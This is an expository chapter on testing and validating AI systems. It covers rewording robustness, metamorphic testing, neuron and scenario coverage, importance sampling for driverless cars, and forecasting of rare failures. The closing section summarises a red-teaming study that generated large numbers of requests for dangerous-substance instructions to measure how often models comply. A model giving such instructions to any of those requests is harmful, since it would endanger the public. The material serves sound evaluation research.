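Rabanser and colleagues also tested how agents handle changes that should make no difference. They ran 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid 2026, on two benchmarks. One has 165 questions that require searching the web and reading files. The other simulates airline customer service, where agents cancel bookings and issue refunds. They used only 26 of its 50 tasks because other researchers had found errors in the rest.

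In one study, researchers had GPT-4o write five new versions of each task in the style of real users, with typos, abbreviations and unfinished sentences. They also made some of the agents' tools fail and changed the format of the data the tools returned, such as writing "2:00 PM" instead of "14:00:00". Most models handled the failures and new formats well, but they varied much more in how well they handled rewording. The newest models were generally modestly better at this. Across models released over two years, accuracy rose steadily but reliability improved only slightly.

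Their measure of sensitivity to rewording is the accuracy on reworded tasks divided by the accuracy on the originals, capped at 1. This can miss a lot of brittleness. If the refund agent gets 900 of 1,000 original requests right and 900 of the reworded ones, it scores a perfect 1, even if it got 100 requests right only after rewording and 100 others right only before.

Rewording can also change the task by accident. One original question asks for the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. A reworded version in the paper asks for the population of Paris, so the agent no longer has to identify the country and its capital.

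*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) combines rewording with repetition in a test of 544 simple questions, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The team at Google wrote original questions and kept one only if at least one of five models got it wrong in four attempts, and if people would find it easy and the mistake absurd. They then turned each original into a family of four by adding three questions that change the wording, objects or layout but keep the same logic (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*). A model gets credit for a family only if it answers all four questions correctly four times each, or 16 correct answers in total.

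The five best of 18 models answered 96 to 98 per cent of questions correctly on a single try, but averaged 85.8 per cent on whole families of similar questions. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 97.8 per cent on single questions and 92.4 per cent on families, according to Faisal. The weakest got 18.6 per cent of families right. About 73 per cent of the wrong answers came from misreading pictures, and giving the models more time to reason helped far less with these errors than with errors on text.

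GPT-6.2 Astra's results also show that its errors are concentrated in a small number of families. If it had the same independent 97.8 per cent chance of getting each answer right, it would get all 16 right in only about 70 per cent of families, but it did so in 92.4 per cent. This is better for users than scattered errors, because a tester who finds a family with many errors can avoid using the model for similar questions.

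The team selected questions that at least one model had got wrong, so the scores are not an estimate of how often models fail on simple questions in general. They also don't show that people would be more consistent. Faisal reports that human raters averaged 90.8 per cent on a single try at the original questions, below the best models' scores on all the questions. Because the raters had only one try, their average doesn't show how many people would get 16 out of 16.

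### Testing 1,000 requests in ten versions

The shop's owner can run a similar test on refunds. The idea predates modern neural networks. Rostamzadeh and colleagues cite a 1986 proposal to test language systems on a random sample and, separately, on many phrasings of the same sentence.

The owner first lists changes that should not alter the decision. Customers might make typos, put the order number last, write one long sentence or have a different name. Leaving out the delivery date or adding "I've only worn it once" does not belong on the list, because shop policy might then require a different answer.

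The owner then picks 1,000 requests at random from the log and has a language model write ten versions of each, as Rabanser and colleagues did. Staff decide the right outcome once per request and use it for all ten versions, which takes about 33 hours at two minutes per request. A person should also check at least a sample of the versions. If 1 in 100 accidentally changes the facts, 100 of the 10,000 versions will have the wrong reference answer, and these could easily outnumber the agent's real failures.

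The owner should also choose the pass marks before running any tests, as *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends for financial agents. It also recommends scoring measures such as consistency and rule-following separately, so that a good result on one cannot hide a bad result on another.

Suppose the agent has the failure rates that the owner's operational profile gave for wrongful refusals, and the test produces these results:

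| Kind of request | Requests | Wrong refusals | Requests passed in all ten versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gift returned by its recipient | 10 | 40 of 100 | 0 |
| All others | 990 | 17 of 9,900 | 973 |
| Total | 1,000 | 57 of 10,000 | 973 |

The agent handles 99.4 per cent of messages correctly, but it handles only 97.3 per cent of requests correctly in every version. For the other 27 requests, whether customers get their money can depend on how they word the request. If the agent refuses each gift request in the four versions that do not contain the word "gift", the owner has found that it relies on that word as a shortcut. A test of only the original messages might have missed this if most of them contained the word.

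The remaining 17 failures could have come from the wording or from chance, so the owner should run each of those messages another ten times. If a message fails nearly every time, the wording is the likely cause. If it passes all ten, the original failure was probably due to chance, and rewording the message would not have helped.

The result applies only to the ten kinds of change in the test. Each added version gives a request another chance to fail, so the share of requests that pass every version can only stay the same or fall. The owner should always report the number of versions and compare agents only on the same set. Versions of one request are not independent tests, so the sample size for judging confidence is the 1,000 requests. With 27 requests failing, the owner can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than about 3.7 per cent of all such requests would fail in at least one version.

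The 0.57 per cent of messages that failed isn't an estimate of the failure rate in use either, unless customers word their messages the way the language model did. The owner still needs the plain random sample to estimate that rate.

### Checking answers against each other

In the refund test, staff had to decide the right outcome for 1,000 requests. Metamorphic testing avoids this by checking whether a system's answers are consistent with each other. T. Y. Chen and colleagues proposed it in 1998 for programs whose correct output nobody knows in advance. For example, a tester who doesn't know the sine of 1.3 can still use the fact that sin(x) equals sin(π − x). If a program's results for 1.3 and π − 1.3 differ by more than rounding error, at least one of them is wrong.

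A tester changes an input x in a known way to get T(x), runs the system on both, and checks whether the two outputs are related as they should be. Sometimes the outputs should be the same. For example, flipping a photograph of a damaged mug from left to right does not change whether the mug is damaged, so the classifier should give both photographs the same label.

Other relations are less strict. If the agent accepts a return 25 days after delivery, it should also accept the same return after 15 days. If it refunds £20 for a shirt and £30 for shoes from the same order, it should refund £50 for both together, unless the shop has a rule about discounts or postage. A short program can check thousands of such pairs.

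In work published in 2019, Zhi Quan Zhou and Liqun Sun applied the method to Apollo, the driverless-car software of the Chinese company Baidu. They took real laser-scanner data and added a few random points outside the area where the car would drive. These points should never make the software miss an obstacle inside that area. Without labeling any obstacles, the researchers found that the software sometimes stopped detecting obstacles it had detected before, and that this happened more often as they added more points.

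A broken relation shows that at least one answer is wrong but not which one. Suppose the shop runs 2,000 photographs and their mirror images through the classifier, and 60 pairs get different labels. Since there are only two labels, exactly one answer in each of those pairs is wrong, so the classifier has made at least 60 errors in 4,000 answers, a failure rate of at least 1.5 per cent on this set. There may be many more errors, because the check misses a cracked mug that the classifier calls undamaged in both pictures. Metamorphic testing can therefore prove that a failure rate is too high but not that it is low enough.

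The refund agent may answer the same message differently on two runs, so the owner should run some messages twice without changing them to measure how often this happens. If 2 per cent of repeated messages get different decisions, the owner should expect about 2 per cent of changed messages to do so too, even if the change has no effect. The owner should then look for relations that break clearly more often than that.

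## Measuring which situations have been tested

The shop's random sample estimates how often the refund agent fails, but that estimate doesn't show which situations the tests included. For example, the sample might contain no gift bought with a voucher and returned from abroad. Testers measure this with coverage, the share of a defined set of situations or internal states that the tests have exercised. Coverage is fairly easy to define for an ordinary program but much harder for a learned system.

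### Coverage in ordinary software

Suppose an ordinary program pays a refund if the customer writes within 30 days of delivery and the goods are either unused or arrived damaged. Statement coverage is the share of the program's lines that run at least once during the tests. A line that no test has run could contain any mistake, so low coverage is a clear warning, but high coverage is weaker evidence that the program is correct. If the program mistakenly counts the 30 days from the order date, every test runs the faulty line, and most still pass. Statement coverage also cannot reveal a line that the programmer forgot to write.

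Branch coverage requires each decision to come out both ways, which here takes only one request that the program pays and one that it refuses. If both requests concern unused goods, nobody has checked the rule for damaged ones. Modified condition/decision coverage, or MC/DC, closes this gap. For each condition in a decision, the tests must include two cases in which only that condition changes and the decision changes with it. Four tests are enough for the refund rule:

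| Test | Within 30 days | Unused | Arrived damaged | Program should pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| 2 | No | Yes | No | No |
| 3 | Yes | No | No | No |
| 4 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

Tests 1 and 2 differ only in the date, tests 1 and 3 only in whether the goods are unused, and tests 3 and 4 only in whether they arrived damaged. A decision with n conditions usually needs n + 1 such tests, while trying every combination takes 2<sup>n</sup>. For ten conditions, that is 11 tests instead of 1,024. Aviation requires MC/DC, among other rigorous practices, for its most critical software instead of setting a numerical failure limit.

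### From lines of code to neurons

A neural network runs the same lines of code for every input, because everything it has learned is stored in its numerical weights. In *DeepXplore*, Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017) found that a single random input ran 100 per cent of the code in most of the networks they tested. Code coverage cannot rise after that, however many situations remain untested.

Pei and colleagues proposed covering the neurons instead. A neuron is one of the network's small calculating units, which combines the outputs of earlier neurons into a single number. The tester chooses a threshold t, runs all the test inputs, and counts a neuron as covered if its output exceeded t on at least one of them:

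neuron coverage = neurons that exceeded t at least once / all neurons

In one example, a small network that tells cars from faces has eight neurons. A picture of a red car pushes five of them above zero, so it covers 62.5 per cent of the neurons. In most of the real networks, a single input that ran all the code covered less than 10 per cent of the neurons.

DeepXplore then uses this measure to search for new tests. It starts with several networks trained for the same job and an input that they all label alike. It picks one network and changes the input step by step to lower that network's confidence in the shared label, keep the others' confidence high, and raise the output of a neuron that no test has yet activated. To keep the input plausible, it limits the changes, for example to brightening or darkening the whole photograph. The search ends when the networks disagree, since at least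 one of them must then be wrong.

DeepXplore tested 15 networks and found thousands of inputs that caused errors, at an average of about one a second on a laptop. One driving network correctly steered left in one picture, but steered right into the guardrail when the picture was slightly darker.

This success does not show that coverage is useful, because the search tried to raise coverage and find disagreement at the same time. Pei and colleagues acknowledged that high neuron coverage alone might not produce many failures. They included it partly to keep the search from repeatedly finding the same underlying fault in different forms. *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) argued that the failures researchers had attributed to high coverage probably came from the search for wrong answers.

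The measure also misses untested combinations of features. Pei and colleagues motivated it with the example of a clown, whose red nose might lead the network to label the face as a car. But a red car activates the neuron for "red" and an ordinary face activates the neuron for "nose", so both neurons count as covered even if no one has tested a clown.

Researchers have since proposed many finer measures. *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks* (Usman, Sun and colleagues, 2022) compares several. One divides each neuron's range of outputs into sections and counts how many the tests reach. Another is a version of MC/DC for networks, which Wiesbrock explains tests how simple features combine into complex ones. Wiesbrock thinks such measures can point to systematic errors but cannot show that a system works well enough in use.

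### Does higher neuron coverage reveal more failures?

Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020) tested the assumption in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* They took two standard methods for making adversarial examples and added a term to activate more neurons. By varying the term's strength, they produced 2,095 sets of test images with different levels of coverage for eight networks that read digits, labelled photographs or steered a car.

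Neuron coverage was a poor guide to how many failures a test set would find. Only 2 of the 64 results showed a strong positive correlation between coverage and the number of failures found, and 33 showed a negative one. Higher coverage also tended to make the images less natural, with a negative correlation in 44 of 64 results, and sometimes skewed the networks' answers towards a few labels. The researchers warned against making neuron coverage the goal when generating tests, because this can sacrifice other things testers want, but they did not call the measure useless.

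Later work mostly supports this conclusion. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) repeated an earlier comparison and confirmed that searching directly for wrong answers uncovers more defects than searching for higher coverage. *Software Testing for Machine Learning* notes that it is easy to find a set of inputs that activates every neuron, even in a network that trivial adversarial examples can fool.

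In *Antidote or Placebo?*, Ren, Song and colleagues (2026) tested whether new texts raise a language model's coverage because the model fails on them or just because they are new. They took 5,000 texts that a model classified correctly and made two altered copies of the set. In one copy, small changes such as "medicine" becoming "medicwne" made the model answer wrongly, while similar changes in the other left its answers right. Adding either copy raised coverage, but the texts the model got wrong raised it only about 0.3 per cent more than the others, so almost the whole increase came from adding new texts.

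Ren and colleagues found that coverage is better at measuring variety. In 26 of 33 comparisons, coverage scores were higher for a varied set of texts than for sets made mostly of slightly altered copies. But the scores depend heavily on the tester's settings. For the same texts, neuron coverage of the model Llama-2 was 97 per cent with a threshold of 0.25, 60 per cent with 0.5 and 37 per cent with 0.75.

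Removing the threshold causes other problems. Neural coverage, a measure from 2023, adds up how widely the neurons' outputs spread and how they vary together. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026) showed in *Revisiting “Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing”* that the score can fall when a tester adds tests. If a neuron outputs +10 and −10 on two inputs, the variance is 100. Adding inputs that produce +5 and −5 reduces it to 62.5, although the larger set still includes the first two inputs. The original method avoids this by ignoring inputs that lower the score, but the result then depends on the order of the tests. Shuffling them changed the score by up to 10.4 per cent. The score also has no maximum, so a tester cannot use it to decide when to stop.

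Kim and colleagues also point out a weakness in the evidence against coverage. Most experiments count only adversarial examples as failures, and a test set made entirely of them may find many failures while covering little ordinary behaviour. They want researchers to compare measures on a wider range of faults, including programming mistakes and badly chosen training settings.

*Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction* (2024) raises a more basic objection that better experiments would not remove. High neuron coverage means that the tests exercised much of what the network learned in training, so a test set can score well by sharing the training set's biases. If the shop's classifier learned to recognize the grey table in the warehouse, photographs taken on that table will activate the neurons that respond to it and raise coverage, even if the classifier has never learned what a cracked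 handle looks like.

The shop's owner probably cannot calculate neuron coverage for the refund agent, because it requires access to the model's internal activity, which vendors of commercial language models rarely give. On this evidence, the measure would have helped the owner little.

### How surprising is an input?

Jinhan Kim, Robert Feldt and Shin Yoo proposed a different measure, called surprise adequacy, in 2019. According to *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019), the idea is that good tests should be surprising compared with the training data. The tester records the outputs of chosen neurons for each training input, then compares them with the outputs of the same neurons for a new input.

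For a classifier, one version of surprise is the distance from the new input to the most similar training input with the same label, divided by the distance from that training input to the nearest one with a different label. Suppose the network labels a photograph of a mug "damaged", and the neuron outputs for that photograph are 2 units from those of the nearest damaged mug in the training data, which is 8 units from the nearest undamaged one. The surprise is 2/8, or 0.25. If the photograph were 8 units away, the surprise would be 1, and the label would be much more doubtful. *MetaSel* (2025) describes two other versions, one based on how likely the new input's neuron outputs would be given the training data and one that uses a distance adjusted for how the training outputs vary.

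Surprise has no upper limit, so it does not measure coverage by itself. Kim and colleagues explain that testers choose a lower and an upper bound, divide the range between them into buckets, and calculate the share of buckets that contain at least one test. The resulting coverage depends on the bounds, just as neuron coverage depends on the threshold.

A more practical use is to decide which inputs people should label first. Suppose the shop has 2,000 unlabelled photographs and time to check 200. Checking the 200 most surprising ones will probably reveal more of the classifier's mistakes than checking 200 at random, but the share of errors among them would not be the classifier's overall error rate. The method can also miss failures that come from a shortcut. An undamaged mug on the grey table may produce nearly the same neuron outputs as the damaged goods in the training data, so it would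 look unsurprising and the classifier would still label it wrongly.

Few companies seem to find such measures easy to use. *ADEPT* (Kao, Burnham and colleagues, 2026) cites interviews in which practitioners complained of tools that work in incompatible ways, fit poorly with their other software, or have no public code. The ADEPT program combines surprise adequacy, neuron coverage and several other measures, which makes them easier to compare but does not show that a high score means fewer failures in use.

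### Covering every pair of conditions

Testers can also list the situations the system might encounter, without examining its internals. Suppose the owner describes a refund request by ten conditions, such as the reason for the return, the payment method, the customer's language and the number of days since delivery, and gives each condition four values. That makes 4<sup>10</sup>, or 1,048,576, combinations. Staff who took two minutes to judge each one would need about 35,000 hours.

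Combinatorial testing covers every pair of values instead. Ten conditions with four values each form 45 pairs of conditions, and each of those can take 4 × 4 = 16 pairs of values, which makes 720. Each request has a value for every condition, so it covers 45 of the 720 pairs, and at least 720/45 = 16 tests are necessary. Sixteen would be enough only if no pair appeared twice, which is impossible with more than five four-valued conditions. For ten conditions, programs that generate these tests typically need about 30.

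This is an efficient way to test ordinary software. If a program fails whenever a gift is refunded as store credit, at least one of the 30 tests will include both conditions and expose the fault. But the tests are only guaranteed to cover every pair of values. They can cover at most 3,600 of the 7,680 combinations of three values, so they could easily miss a fault that occurs only when the gift was also delivered abroad.

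The guarantee is weaker for a learned system, even for pairs. The agent may correctly handle one gift refunded as store credit and fail on the next because the customer worded the message differently. If it fails on one in ten such requests, a single test misses the problem 90 per cent of the time. By the rule of three, showing that the agent fails on fewer than 1 in 100 requests with a given pair takes about 300 tests of that pair without a failure. Doing this for all 720 pairs takes at least 720 × 300 / 45 = 4,800 tests.

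The pass rate over such a list does not estimate the failure rate either, because rare and common situations get about the same number of tests. Wiesbrock therefore considers combinatorial test results for AI systems invalid without information about how often each situation occurs in use. The list is still an easy way to find combinations that the agent always handles badly, including some that a random sample would rarely contain.

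Photographs are harder to describe by a list of conditions. Input distribution coverage, one of the measures in ADEPT, uses a second neural network to learn features that summarize the inputs, then counts the combinations of features that the tests contain. Kim and colleagues report that this measure correlates strongly with finding faults. It does not require access to the system's internals, but the quality of the features depends on the data used to train the second network.

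### Scenario coverage and WM-Cov

Engineers who test driverless cars use a similar approach called scenario coverage. They define a scenario, such as turning left across oncoming traffic, and describe it with variables such as the speed of the nearest car, the gap in front of it and the weather. They divide each variable into groups of values, called bins, and calculate the share of bins, or of combinations of bins, that at least one test has covered. Some versions also count driving skills, such as yielding, and check how the car behaves when it leaves its operational design domain, the conditions it is designed to drive in.

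The width of the bins affects what the score means. If one bin contains all gaps between two and four seconds, a successful turn into a gap of 3.9 seconds counts the whole bin as covered, though the car might crash when the gap is 2.1 seconds.

Some developers now use world models, which are learned simulators that generate the surroundings as the car drives and respond to its actions. These add another complication, because a tester may ask for a pedestrian crossing at night in the rain and get a daytime scene with no pedestrian. A crash may also come from an error in the simulated map.

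Cui, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *WM-Cov*, propose counting separately the situations that the tester requested, those that actually occurred, and those that remain after a check removes duplicates and simulator errors. In 360 requests to one such simulator, 304 produced a complete run and 56 only a partial one. In another simulator's logs, 690 of 1,219 dangerous-looking events turned out to be simulator errors. They also compared ways of choosing 100 of those events as evidence:

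| Events chosen for | Coverage score | Genuine failures | Simulator errors or invalid events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest risk | 0.09 | 100 | 0 |
| Widest coverage | 0.24 | 17 | 58 |
| WM-Cov's combined score | 0.23 | 99 | 0 |

Choosing for coverage alone produced a sample that was mostly errors, and choosing for risk alone found the same few situations repeatedly. WM-Cov's score penalizes the kind of errors counted in the last column, so its zero there is less impressive.

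WM-Cov also has a rule for stopping. The tester looks at a recent window of runs and stops when coverage is growing little, few new kinds of genuine failure are appearing, and the uncertainty interval around the estimated failure rate is narrow. The simulator must also be producing few errors, and no required situation may be missing. The tester sets the thresholds.

The three conditions rule out different mistakes. A test programme can fill every bin while still finding new failures in them, or find no new failures because it keeps repeating easy runs. When the acceptable failure rate is very low, the condition on uncertainty is usually the hardest to meet, because it requires roughly as many runs as the rule of three.

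Cui and colleagues demonstrated the rule on an artificial collection of runs. Testing stopped after 66 runs, compared with 109 when they chose runs for coverage alone. As they describe it, the rule in this demonstration checked coverage, new failures and simulator errors, but not the uncertainty interval. Even if all 66 runs had been random and free of failures, they would have shown only that the failure rate was below about 1 in 22, with 95 per cent confidence. Cui and colleagues say their evidence does not establish that any amount of testing is sufficient for safety.

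### Estimating what remains unseen

WM-Cov's second condition asks whether new kinds of failure have stopped appearing. The Good-Turing estimate turns this into a probability. Alan Turing devised it during wartime codebreaking, and his colleague I. J. Good published it in 1953. It says that the chance that the next test reveals a new kind of failure is about:

kinds of failure seen exactly once / number of tests

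A test removed at random from the results shows a kind of failure that none of the remaining tests showed only if that kind appears exactly once in the results. The share of such tests is therefore a good guide to how often one more test would show a new kind of failure.

Suppose the owner runs 30,000 random requests and finds 20 kinds of wrong payment, 12 of which occurred exactly once. The agent has already exceeded its limit of 1 wrong payment in 10,000 requests. The chance that the next request reveals a new kind is about 12/30,000, or 4 in 10,000. So even if the vendor fixed all 20 kinds and changed nothing else, the unseen kinds would still cause about 4 wrong payments in 10,000 requests, four times the limit. In a month of 100,000 requests, that is about 40 payments to the wrong person.

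The count of 12 kinds seen once is partly luck. A common approximation for the standard error of the estimate is the square root of the number of kinds seen once plus twice the number seen twice, divided by the number of tests. If 4 of the 20 kinds occurred exactly twice, that is √(12 + 8) / 30,000, or about 1.5 in 10,000, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 1 to 7 in 10,000. Even if the estimate were zero, some kinds of failure could remain unseen. A kind that occurs once in 10,000 requests has about a 5 per cent chance of never appearing in 30,000 tests.

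The estimate assumes that the tests are independent random draws from the same mix of requests that the agent will receive next. It therefore does not apply to a list built to cover all pairs, to the most surprising photographs, or to requests written to trick the agent. It also assumes that the agent stays the same and that the oracle detects every kind of failure.

The most awkward problem is deciding what counts as one kind of failure. If the owner files every wrong payment under "wrong person", there is one kind, seen many times, and the estimate is zero. If the owner treats every wrong payment as unique, the estimate equals the whole failure rate. A sensible rule is to group failures that one repair would fix, but with a learned system nobody knows in advance which failures those are. Cui and colleagues had the same difficulty when they checked the labels on 141 simulated events. The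 two sets of labels matched exactly on only 41 per cent, mainly because of disagreement over which events were duplicates. The owner should choose the grouping rule before looking at the results, have two people apply it separately, and report the estimate under both groupings if they differ.

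## Searching for rare failures

If the refund agent pays the wrong person on 1 request in 10,000, a random sample of 30,000 requests will contain about three wrong payments. The owner learns very little from the others. The owner can learn more per test by choosing requests on which the agent is more likely to fail, but then needs a way to convert the results into a failure rate for ordinary use.

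### Testing hard cases more often

Importance sampling does this conversion. The owner has already used a simple form of it, by testing gift returns more often than customers send them and then weighting the results. Importance sampling applies the same correction to each input. Let P(x) be the probability that request x arrives in real use, q(x) the probability that the tester picks it, and fails(x) the chance that the agent fails on it. Multiplying and dividing by q(x) leaves the failure rate unchanged:

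P(failure) = Σ fails(x) × P(x) = Σ fails(x) × [P(x) / q(x)] × q(x)

The last sum is an average over requests picked with probability q(x). The tester can therefore pick n requests that way, give each failure the weight w(x) = P(x) / q(x), add up the weights and divide by n:

estimated failure rate = (1/n) × Σ w(x), summed over the tests that failed

A failure on a request that the tester picks 50 times as often as customers send it counts as one fiftieth of a failure.

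Suppose the owner suspects that mistyped order numbers cause wrong payments. Only 1 per cent of real requests contain one, but the owner builds a 10,000-request test in which half do, and picks the other half at random from the rest of the log. The weights are 0.01 / 0.5 = 0.02 for mistyped requests and 0.99 / 0.5 = 1.98 for the others. The agent pays the wrong person on 40 of the 5,000 mistyped requests and on none of the others. The estimated failure rate is 40 × 0.02 / 10,000, or 0.8 in 10,000, just inside the limit. A plain random sample would need about 500,000 requests to contain 40 such failures.

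That saving applies only to the failures the owner was looking for. If the agent handles 5,000 other requests without a failure, the rule of three shows only that it fails on fewer than about 6 in 10,000 such requests. A single failure among them would raise the estimate by 1.98 in 10,000, to 2.8 in 10,000, far over the limit. To support the claim, the owner still needs either about 30,000 tests of the other requests or a strong reason to believe that they never lead to wrong payments, such as a check in ordinary code.

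### When the search leaves something out

The estimate is right on average only if q(x) is above zero for every request that can arrive and cause a failure. Suppose the agent also confuses customers who share a name. These customers send 1 request in 1,000, and the agent pays the wrong customer 20 per cent of the time. That adds 2 wrong payments per 10,000 requests, so the true rate is 2.8 per 10,000.

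The owner's 5,000 other requests would include about five from such customers and, on average, one failure. More than a third of the time, the requests would include no failure, and the estimate would stay at 0.8. The estimate varies a lot from one test to the next, but it is right on average. Now suppose a language model writes those 5,000 requests and never invents two customers with the same name. The estimate would then stay near 0.8, which is 3.5 times too low, no matter how many requests the model wrote.

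One protection is to draw part of every test at random from real use. If a tenth of the tests come from the whole log, no weight can exceed 10, and every kind of request in the log has some chance of appearing. *Test Against High-Dimensional Uncertainties* (2022) describes a second, building q from several parts so that it covers each separate region of dangerous cases.

Automated searches can also miss some kinds of failure. Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, tested the software of a commercial driverless lorry in a simulation where another vehicle cuts in ahead. They added errors to the lorry's estimate of that vehicle's position. In 2,000 runs with random errors, the lorry never crashed. They then used reinforcement learning to train a program to choose plausible errors that led to a collision. It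 caused a collision in about 95 per cent of 300 runs, but the collisions all followed a similar pattern. A second method repeatedly trained a generative model on the most dangerous runs so far. It caused only nine collisions in 300 runs, but they were more varied and came from errors that were much more likely to occur. In four of the nine, no braking could have prevented the crash, so only five counted as failures of the lorry's planning software.

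Neither percentage is a failure rate, because both programs chose errors in order to cause collisions. The developers learned which situations they needed to fix, all of which had been missed by 2,000 random runs without a failure.

### Accelerated driving tests

The best-known use of importance sampling for driverless cars appears in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, published in *Nature* in 2023 by Feng, Sun and colleagues. They trained simulated cars to drive like people in recorded traffic, except at selected moments, when the cars made dangerous manoeuvres around the car under test. Since very few moments of driving could lead to a crash, they trained the simulated cars only on those moments. The cars failed to learn when trained on all the data.

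To weight a test, researchers divide the probability of each manoeuvre in real traffic by its probability in the test, then multiply these ratios across all time steps. If a driver would cut in at 1 in 1,000 opportunities in real traffic but does so at half of them in the test, each cut-in multiplies the weight by 0.002. If a crash takes two cut-ins, together they multiply it by 0.000004. In one simulation, the tested car crashed about once in 310 drives of 400 metres. After weighting, the rate agreed with the roughly 1 in 6 million that the researchers measured in ordinary simulated traffic.

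The table shows how many tests each approach needed to estimate the crash rate to within 30 per cent. On the tracks, a real car drove among virtual ones.

| Setting | Ordinary tests | Accelerated tests | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated two-lane highway, 400 m | 190 million | 91,000 | 2,100 times |
| Simulated three-lane highway, 25 km | 1.7 million | 1,800 | 940 times |
| Simulated roundabout | 8.9 million | 3,760 | 2,400 times |
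| Real car on a highway track | 25 million | 156 | 160,000 times |
| Real car on an urban track | 21 million | 117 | 180,000 times |

The method could also mislead. In one variant, the simulated cars learned from their own latest behaviour instead of from a fixed policy. The tested car crashed more and more often during training, which looked like progress, but the finished test underestimated its crash rate. The experiments also varied only the traffic and the shape of the road, so a car that fails in heavy rain would have passed, just as the shop's agent could pass a test with no namesakes.

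Several of the same researchers have since turned the method into a proposed test for outside evaluators to use. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I*, simulate drivers who make human mistakes, such as overlooking a neighbouring car. They adjust the frequency of each mistake until the mix of simulated crashes resembles the real one. In *Part II*, the simulated drivers crashed 2.93 times per million miles, against 3.00 in Michigan's crash records. This match is weaker evidence than a successful prediction would be, because the researchers had tuned the simulation to crash statistics. They had no real data to check the simulated speeds and traffic density against.

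They then tested Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system. It crashed about 3 times per 1,000 miles, roughly 1,000 times the human rate, and failed 8 of 14 tests of particular skills. In the test with pedestrians crossing away from a marked crossing, 79 per cent of cases ended in a collision. The tests also exposed unexpected stops at some roundabouts, which its developers then fixed. But a car that crashes about every 330 miles would soon crash in ordinary simulation too. Acceleration matters most for cars about as safe as human drivers, and this result is little evidence of how accurate the method is for them.

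### Whether the simulator is right

Simulated miles are no longer scarce. Waymo (2026) describes an automated critic that reviews millions of road miles a week and tens of billions of simulated ones. The simulated miles alone exceed the 8.8 billion that Kalra and Paddock calculated would be needed to measure a human-level death rate. If the simulator models crashes inaccurately, however, more miles will only give a more precise estimate of the wrong rate.

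*The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) reviews 235 studies of the difference between simulation and reality. An inaccurate simulator can miss failures that would happen on the road, which gives false confidence, or produce failures that would not, which wastes engineers' time. Earlier experiments had found that different simulators give different results for the same driving system, and that only some failures found in simulation recur on real vehicles. Most of the studies tried to make simulation more realistic, but realistic images do not prove that a car would pass and fail the same tests in simulation and on the road. Only 61 studies measured more than one of the things that could differ, such as what the sensors detect, how the car moves and how often it crashes.

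Learned simulators have intensified the dispute. Waymo's simulator can generate tornadoes and stray elephants, which its cars would almost never meet on the road. In Axios' *Robotaxis are learning to drive in an AI-simulated world* (2026), Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the American road safety regulator, calls it hubris to use simulated data both to build such simulators and to validate them. Philip Koopman of Carnegie Mellon University asks, "Where's the ground truth?" Waymo points to its road record. Its own research found that its cars had a tenth as many serious-injury crashes as human drivers over 127 million miles. That is good evidence about the cars Waymo has already driven, but it does not show that the simulator would expose a new car's rare faults.

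Waabi, another developer, offers more direct evidence by comparing paired drives in simulation and reality, and reports a "realism score" of 99.7 per cent. Paired tests are the right kind of check, but most driving is ordinary, so the average could be this high even if the simulator misrepresented every dangerous moment. A buyer should ask for the score on near-misses and failures alone. The refund agent's owner has the same problem with simulated customers, who may be more patient and explain themselves better than real ones.

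### Forecasting from the worst scores

Because a language model's answers to the same request vary, a tester can measure how likely each request is to cause a failure, even if no failure has happened yet. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) define a request's elicitation probability as the chance that it produces the unwanted behaviour on any one attempt. They forecast the highest such probability among far more requests than they tested.

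The method starts with the elicitation probability p of each test request. For some behaviours, the tester can calculate p directly from the probabilities that the model assigns to words; otherwise the tester has to run the request many times. The tester then converts each p to a score:

ψ = −ln(−ln p)

Extreme value theory, the mathematics of unusually large values, suggests that the highest scores rise linearly with the logarithm of the number of requests. Jones and colleagues fit a line to the ten highest scores and extend it to larger numbers of requests.

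Suppose the owner tests 1,000 refund requests. The worst request in 100 typically leads to a wrong payment on 1 attempt in 10,000, and the worst in 1,000 on 1 attempt in 1,000. Written as powers of ten, these are 10<sup>−4</sup> and 10<sup>−3</sup>, so a tenfold increase in requests reduced the exponent by a quarter. On a straight line, the next tenfold increase does the same:

| Worst request among | Chance of a wrong payment per attempt |
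|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 10,000 | about 1 in 180 |
| 100,000 | about 1 in 49 |

The last row is a month of the shop's traffic. The owner can also combine the forecast with the measured probabilities to estimate the chance of at least one failure in a month. That chance can be high even when each request is very unlikely to fail. If each of 100,000 requests had a 1 in 100,000 chance of a wrong payment, the shop would have a 63 per cent chance of at least one that month.

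Jones and colleagues tested the method on older Claude models. They had another model write 100,000 requests for instructions on making each of 19 dangerous substances, then used samples of 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72 per cent of the time, and 86 per cent of the time in the most quoted case, which used 900 requests to forecast for 90,000. Their method underestimated the risk 34 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent for a simpler method that fitted a standard curve to all the scores.

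The forecasts were off by an average of 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50. If 72 per cent of them were within a factor of ten, the rest must have been off by a factor of thousands on average. Most of these misses probably concerned tiny probabilities, since the average error in the probabilities themselves was below 0.02. But for a system used billions of times, the difference between a failure rate of one in a million and one in a billion matters a great deal.

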